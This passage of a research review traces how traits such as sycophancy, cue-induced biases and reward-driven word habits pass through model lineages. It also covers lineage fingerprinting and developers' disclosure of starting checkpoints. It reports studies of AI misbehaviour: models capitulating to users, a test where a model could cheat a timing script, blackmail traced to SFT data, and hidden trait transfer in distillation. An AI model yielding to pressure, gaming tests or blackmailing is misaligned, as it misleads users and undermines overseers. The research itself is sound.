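A trait may also require both the data and the starting checkpoint. In same-model distillation, the teacher's data supplies the trait, but much of the data's effect depends on the student's starting weights. Dividing such a trait into a share from the data and a share from the checkpoint makes little sense, just as Yang and Park could not attribute good results to initial weights or data order alone.

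Searching the training data for the habit can't rule out transfer either. The number lists contained no animals, and Conmy's filtered data contained almost nothing about China. The student's habit may also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, ranked 30 possible answers by how much each gained in probability after distillation from a teacher with the same starting checkpoint. In 75% of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who checked the student only for emerald could miss most of what it had learned.

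## Observation of released models and their lineages

Separating a checkpoint's influence from a teacher's takes extra training runs, which developers of large models rarely publish. Researchers can still compare published checkpoints to see when a behaviour appears and which earlier model most resembles the finished one. These comparisons cover far more models than any controlled experiment, but they are weaker evidence about causes because several things usually change between one published checkpoint and the next.

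### A sycophancy test for 741 checkpoints

Sycophancy is the tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion or an objection but no new evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured it in 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, including 504 checkpoints from pretraining.

Models at different stages give different first answers, which makes their second answers hard to compare. Huang and Cai therefore wrote the first answer themselves. Each trial has four steps:

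1. A user describes an action and asks whether it was morally wrong or acceptable. In one of the 240 stories, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.
2. The researchers insert a verdict as if the model had given it. They run every story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable".
3. The user replies with an opinion, with a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", or with a neutral remark about looking at the question again.
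4. The model gives a second verdict, and the researchers read off the probability of each of the two words.

The neutral remark is the control. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, so a raw count of changed answers would have made it look very sycophantic. Capitulation is the increase that pressure adds:

capitulation = P(drops the verdict | user disagrees) − P(drops the verdict | neutral remark)

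The score averages over both planted verdicts, so it measures how far pressure moves a model, whether the model abandons a wrong verdict or a right one.

### How much a model yields

Capitulation appeared at different points in training across lineages. In Olmo 3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instructions entered the training data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first published checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed low through 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning.

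In most of these lineages, sycophancy was present before post-training began, although people often blame it on preference training. Across 29 lineages, capitulation changed by a median of 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some and falling in others. Post-training can also move two models from the same base in opposite directions. It lowered capitulation in Olmo 3 7B Instruct and raised it in Olmo 3 7B Think, by roughly 0.15 or less.

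The timing in Olmo 3 fits the idea that instructions cause the rise but doesn't prove it. Midtraining also added more mathematics and code, and Apertus had instruction-style text in its pretraining data without a similar rise.

### Which questions it yields on

Two models with the same average susceptibility to user disagreement can drop their verdicts on different questions. Meta's Instruct model and Hermes 3 both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base. When a user disagreed about the peanut story, the chance that Hermes 3 would drop its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's model rose from 49% to 60%.

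Huang and Cai call the list of a model's 240 individual pressure effects its item map. They asked how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the finished model's. Two maps could match simply because both models waver on the same questions even without pressure, so the researchers first predicted the finished map from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone. They then added the checkpoint's own map and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared:

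I = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without it)

If the unpressured answers alone leave an error of 100 and adding the map cuts it to 15, I is 0.85. The researchers computed these errors on questions they had not used to fit the prediction. The table gives I as a percentage, for opinions that contradict the planted verdict. A sibling is a released model trained along another route from the same base.

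| Released model | Base | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 8B | 3 | 44 | 85 | 19 (Meta's Instruct) |
| Tülu-3 70B | −1 | 69 | 98 | 44 (Hermes 3) |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 15 | 46 | 92 | 11 (Think) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 9 | 92 | 93 | 14 (Instruct) |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 4 | 41 | 93 | 17 (Think) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 14 | 90 | 94 | 21 (Instruct) |

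The base model contributed very little to the final map, with a median of 3% across 29 lineages. Nearly all of the map came from SFT and DPO, in proportions that depended on the recipe. The two Think models had almost their final map after SFT, while the others got much of theirs from DPO. OLMo 2 32B is an exception, since most of its map formed during RL.

The DPO column somewhat overstates how much the model's own route matters. Only a final stage of RL separates a DPO checkpoint from the released model, and RL after DPO usually changes the map little. Two complete post-training runs separate the released model from a sibling. The gap between 85% and 19% therefore partly reflects how much training lies between the models being compared.

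Olmo 3 is a more direct test of a starting checkpoint's influence, because Instruct training begins from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. On a version of the measure that covers all 13 pressure lines, this checkpoint removes 89% of the remaining error for the 7B Think model. For the Instruct models, no checkpoint along the Think route removes more than 23%. The Olmo developers had found that starting from the Think SFT checkpoint improved Instruct's benchmark scores. Most of the pattern of yielding therefore did not carry over from the starting checkpoint, although ability did.

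A second set of 240 questions asked whether factual claims were true. On these questions, siblings predicted the Olmo models better than they had on the moral stories, but predicted the Tülu-3 models worse. Think removed 43% of the remaining error for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, compared with 11% on the moral stories, while the best sibling of Tülu-3 8B removed 1%, compared with 19%.

The map can help auditors who can't examine every question choose which ones to examine. For Tülu-3 70B, the researchers listed the fifth of questions on which the model yielded most. A list drawn from its own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct and one drawn from a sibling was 50% correct, compared with 20% for random choice. A list of the questions on which the model wavered most without pressure was 0% correct.

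### RL straight from the base

The base was a much better guide to models that skipped SFT. The Olmo 3 developers trained five 7B models by RL directly from the base. For these models, Huang and Cai found that the base removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error, again over all 13 lines, compared with 9% for Instruct and 4% for Think.

| RL-Zero model | Plain "User" and "Assistant" labels | The model's own chat format |
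|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94 | 76 |
| Code | 91 | 58 |
| General | 81 | 20 |
| Mixed tasks | 58 | 16 |
| Instruction following | 33 | 5 |

This agrees with earlier evidence that RL changes a model's features less than SFT does. But the base's advantage is much smaller in the chat format and almost vanishes for instruction following. The mathematics and code models resemble the base most, perhaps because their training rewarded nothing related to a user's opinions.

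To look for inherited information that doesn't show in behaviour, the researchers also added readings of the base's internal activations to the prediction. This removed a further 7% of the error for the 7B Olmo models and 17–18% for the 32B ones. Activations from eight unrelated lineages gave gains that usually ranged up to 3–11%, and the uncertainty of the base figures overlaps with that range or ends at its edge. The base may therefore hold a little hidden information about where its descendants will yield, but the evidence is weak.

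### The missing repeat runs

Each lineage in this study is a single training run, and the error bars show variation between questions. A released model's pattern could therefore come from its post-training data or from the random seed.

Repeating Tülu-3's post-training from the same Llama base with a new seed would help settle this question. If the two finished models predicted each other about as well as Tülu-3's DPO checkpoint predicts Tülu-3, then the base and the data together would determine the pattern. If they matched no better than siblings do, the pattern would be largely due to chance in the training run. The second result is quite possible, since the 100 copies of BERT differed widely despite identical data.

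Measuring the base's influence would require another branch that applies Tülu-3's post-training to a different base. Published checkpoints can't replace this experiment or one that varies only the seed, because no two lineages in the collection differ only in seed or only in base. Huang and Cai acknowledge that data, objectives, training length and model size all change together.

### Cue-induced biases appear at SFT

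Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a stronger conclusion about post-training in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue might be a user's guess, an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly labelled examples or a fake earlier answer from the model itself. In a flip, the model answers correctly without the cue but gives the cue's wrong answer with it.

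| Family | Flips, base model | Flips, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Raw counts partly depend on how many questions a model gets right initially, so for OLMo 2 the team also reported rates among the questions the model knew. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, the largest change between any two published stages.

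Qwen is the exception, and its pretraining data might explain why. Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining text for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. The base model could have picked up an assistant's habits that way before any post-training of its own. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility and note that comparing checkpoints can't test it.

They also searched the base models for a hidden version of the biases. They gave each base model the prompts on which its instruction-tuned version had flipped or resisted, and tested whether the base model's activations separated the two groups. Some separation is expected if the flipped questions are harder, so they repeated the test without the cue. Except in Qwen models, the cue improved the separation by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the instruction-tuned models,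 the directions linked to each bias outperformed random directions by 0.20 to 0.31.

The user's guess had the clearest effect on the base models, adding 0.17, while the other cues added 0.03 on average. It is also the cue closest to Huang and Cai's test, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They also agree on Llama. On factual claims, Huang and Cai measured capitulation at only 0.06 in the Llama 3.1 8B base, compared with 0.39 in the Olmo 3 7B base. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of models and cues.

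### Whether this conflicts with a pretraining origin

In a cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak and colleagues found that cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. This study and the two newer ones each measured something different, so this result may be compatible with the newer ones, even though it seems to contradict both.

A bias can first become visible at one stage of training even though an earlier stage set its direction. Some biases in the cross-tuning experiment appeared only with instruction tuning, so a checkpoint study would have traced their origin to SFT. Only swapping the datasets showed that their direction depended on the base model. Gupta and colleagues did not do such a swap, so their result shows when the flips appear but not how much the base model determined them.

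Huang and Cai's measure also leaves out part of what a model might inherit, because it counts only what a checkpoint's map adds to its unpressured answers. At some pretraining checkpoints, the unpressured answers alone explained 30–45% of the variation in the finished model's map. A model that is uncertain about the same stories as its base may have inherited that uncertainty, but the measure excludes it. The base therefore predicts little of the specific response to pressure, but that would be too strong a claim about the whole pattern.

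Cross-tuning compared models on many biases rather than on individual questions about one. The base could therefore influence which biases a model tends towards, while post-training determines which questions reveal them. Researchers could test this by computing item maps for cross-tuned models and checking whether the maps follow the base or the fine-tuning data.

### Traces that survive in the weights

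A model's weights can reveal its origin even when its behaviour has changed a great deal. Companies want tests of a model's origin to detect stolen models and check licences.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that Transformers favour certain tokens before any training. They gave random sequences of tokens to networks with random weights. One network with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same next token for 10.2% of the sequences, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a network with another seed favoured a different token. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style network, which predicted its most common token for less than 0.1% of the sequences.

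Their test for common ancestry, SeedPrint, looks for remains of these preferences:

1. Feed the same random inputs to both models and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Find the units with the highest average activation in each model, and keep those on both lists.
3. For each of these units, measure how closely its responses in the two models rise and fall together across the inputs.
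4. Compare these correlations with the ones that pure noise produces, and report a relationship if chance would explain the difference less than 1% of the time.

After four small networks were trained on about 10 billion tokens, the test matched each one to its own random starting weights. It correctly found no relationship in four mismatched pairs, although all the networks were trained on the same text in the same order.

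Li and colleagues also tested descendants of Llama 2 7B. Code Llama had the most further training, on 500 billion tokens of mostly very different text from the original. SeedPrint still identified it as a descendant (p = 0.002), while two older fingerprinting methods no longer did. SeedPrint's signal was much weaker than in descendants with less further training. Li and colleagues compared Code Llama with the finished Llama 2 rather than its random initialisation, so the similarity may date from pretraining.

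A detectable trace can be far too small to matter. In a hypothetical test with 10,000 random inputs, a correlation of 0.03 would be about three standard errors above zero, enough to count as evidence of a relationship, but it would explain only 0.09% of the variation in a unit's response. Li and colleagues describe their correlations as weak, and the values for related and unrelated models overlap.

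Whether a comparison reveals a difference between models also depends on the inputs. In the two-weight model from the theory section, runs from two starting points end with different weights, yet they give the same prediction for every input whose two numbers are equal, as they were in training. Random sequences of tokens are very unlike normal text, so they may expose differences that no user would ever encounter. Such a difference can still matter later if further training or unusual inputs involve the part of the weights that earlier training did not change.

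A model's outputs reveal less about its lineage than its weights do. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, the likelihood method found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, but only 56% with new examples of the same tasks. Much of the inherited signal was therefore memory of particular examples rather than a general skill. Distances between the weights recovered every link in every tree, but didn't show which model in each linked pair was the parent. The trees were only two or three fine-tuning runs deep, so they don't show how long the signal in the outputs would last under extensive further training.

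Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, build an extra network from the difference in weights between a suspected parent and child, then check whether it accounts for what the child forgot or altered. By their theorem, such a match is necessary for descent, so failing the check is stronger evidence against a claimed relationship than passing is for it.

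None of these tests identifies which behaviours a model inherited from its starting weights. Tülu-3, Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct were all fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, but they yield to users on different questions.

### When Gemini's traits arise

Developers can run cleaner comparisons on their own models than outsiders can. Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's usual SFT, and compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the later training stages.

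One set of tests posed ethical dilemmas and recorded how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it seemed to realise it was being tested. Another measured unsafe answers and needless refusals. In a third, the model had to speed up a program and could cheat the timing script. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout, which the team had not expected.

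This comparison comes close to a controlled branch, because both versions share the same pretrained model. It isolates the effect of the later stages, which was small on these tests. It can't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, because both versions went through those stages. The swapped-answer experiments on Gemini 3 Flash separated them for three traits, and traced date confusion and blackmail mainly to the SFT answers.

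RL in earlier models could also have contributed to the result. If a model that had been through RL wrote some of the SFT answers, the new model could pick up habits from that RL during SFT. Google DeepMind limits its claim to Gemini and expects that the result could change even in later Gemini versions.

SFT looks like a promising place to intervene, although Google DeepMind's attempts to filter out unwanted traits at that stage mostly failed. Adding traits worked better. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a trait and then on conversations demonstrating it. The conversations instilled the trait robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples.

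### The goblin habit in GPT models

The best-documented case of a habit that persisted across several commercial models is ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company noticed after the launch of GPT-5.1 that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. This seemed harmless at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated.

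At the time, ChatGPT offered a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks during RL. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them.

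The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in answers given with those instructions, their use rose by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. Within a single model this is easy to explain, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

OpenAI describes a loop that could then strengthen the habit. Playful answers earned higher rewards, and some contained creature words, so the model wrote such words more often. Its answers later became SFT examples, which made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

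OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5's training run had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblin mentions.

OpenAI traces the goblin habit to a reward and to fine-tuning data. It presents no evidence that GPT-5.5 inherited the habit from its starting checkpoint, and it doesn't name that checkpoint. When a habit recurs in successive models from one company, it can look as if they inherited it through their weights, but this case shows how model-written data can produce the same pattern.

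The account also lacks a controlled test of the data route, because OpenAI doesn't report training a second copy of GPT-5.5 from the same starting weights with the creature examples replaced. If that copy had still talked about goblins, the starting weights and the rest of the model-written data would have become more likely causes.

### What developers disclose about starting checkpoints

Outsiders can only investigate these questions about a model if they know which checkpoint its training started from. Some open developers disclose this. The Olmo 3 report names the starting checkpoint for Instruct, and the developers published the intermediate checkpoints, so Huang and Cai could test what carried over. Their inventory also lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the base of DeepSeek's R1-Distill 70B. Meta had already post-trained this Llama, so a behavior in the DeepSeek model could come from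 Llama's pretraining, Meta's post-training or the R1 answers that DeepSeek used for distillation.

Even open lineages have gaps. K2-Horizon's final stage and much of Apertus's post-training have no public intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers cannot tell when in those stages a behaviour appeared.

Closed developers publish much less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "Model dependencies" as "Not applicable". The entry doesn't specify whether an unreleased internal checkpoint would count as a dependency, so readers can't tell from it whether Opus 5 began from random weights or from an earlier Claude.

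The same document does confirm a route for inheritance through training data. Anthropic used synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models that are not on the market, and may also have used data from employees' use of internal model versions. It doesn't name the models or give the amounts. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside review of the summary, criticises the missing list of models and grades the summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company 0 for disclosing the main sources of user data in its training. User data is relevant to inheritance because saved conversations can contain an earlier model's answers.

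Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps with lineage tests. SeedPrint needs internal activations, the method of Shang and colleagues needs the weights of both models, and the likelihood method needs the probability a model assigns to each token of a supplied answer. A developer who offers only a chat window provides none of these. Outsiders then depend on the developer to say which checkpoint a new model started from and which models generated its training data.
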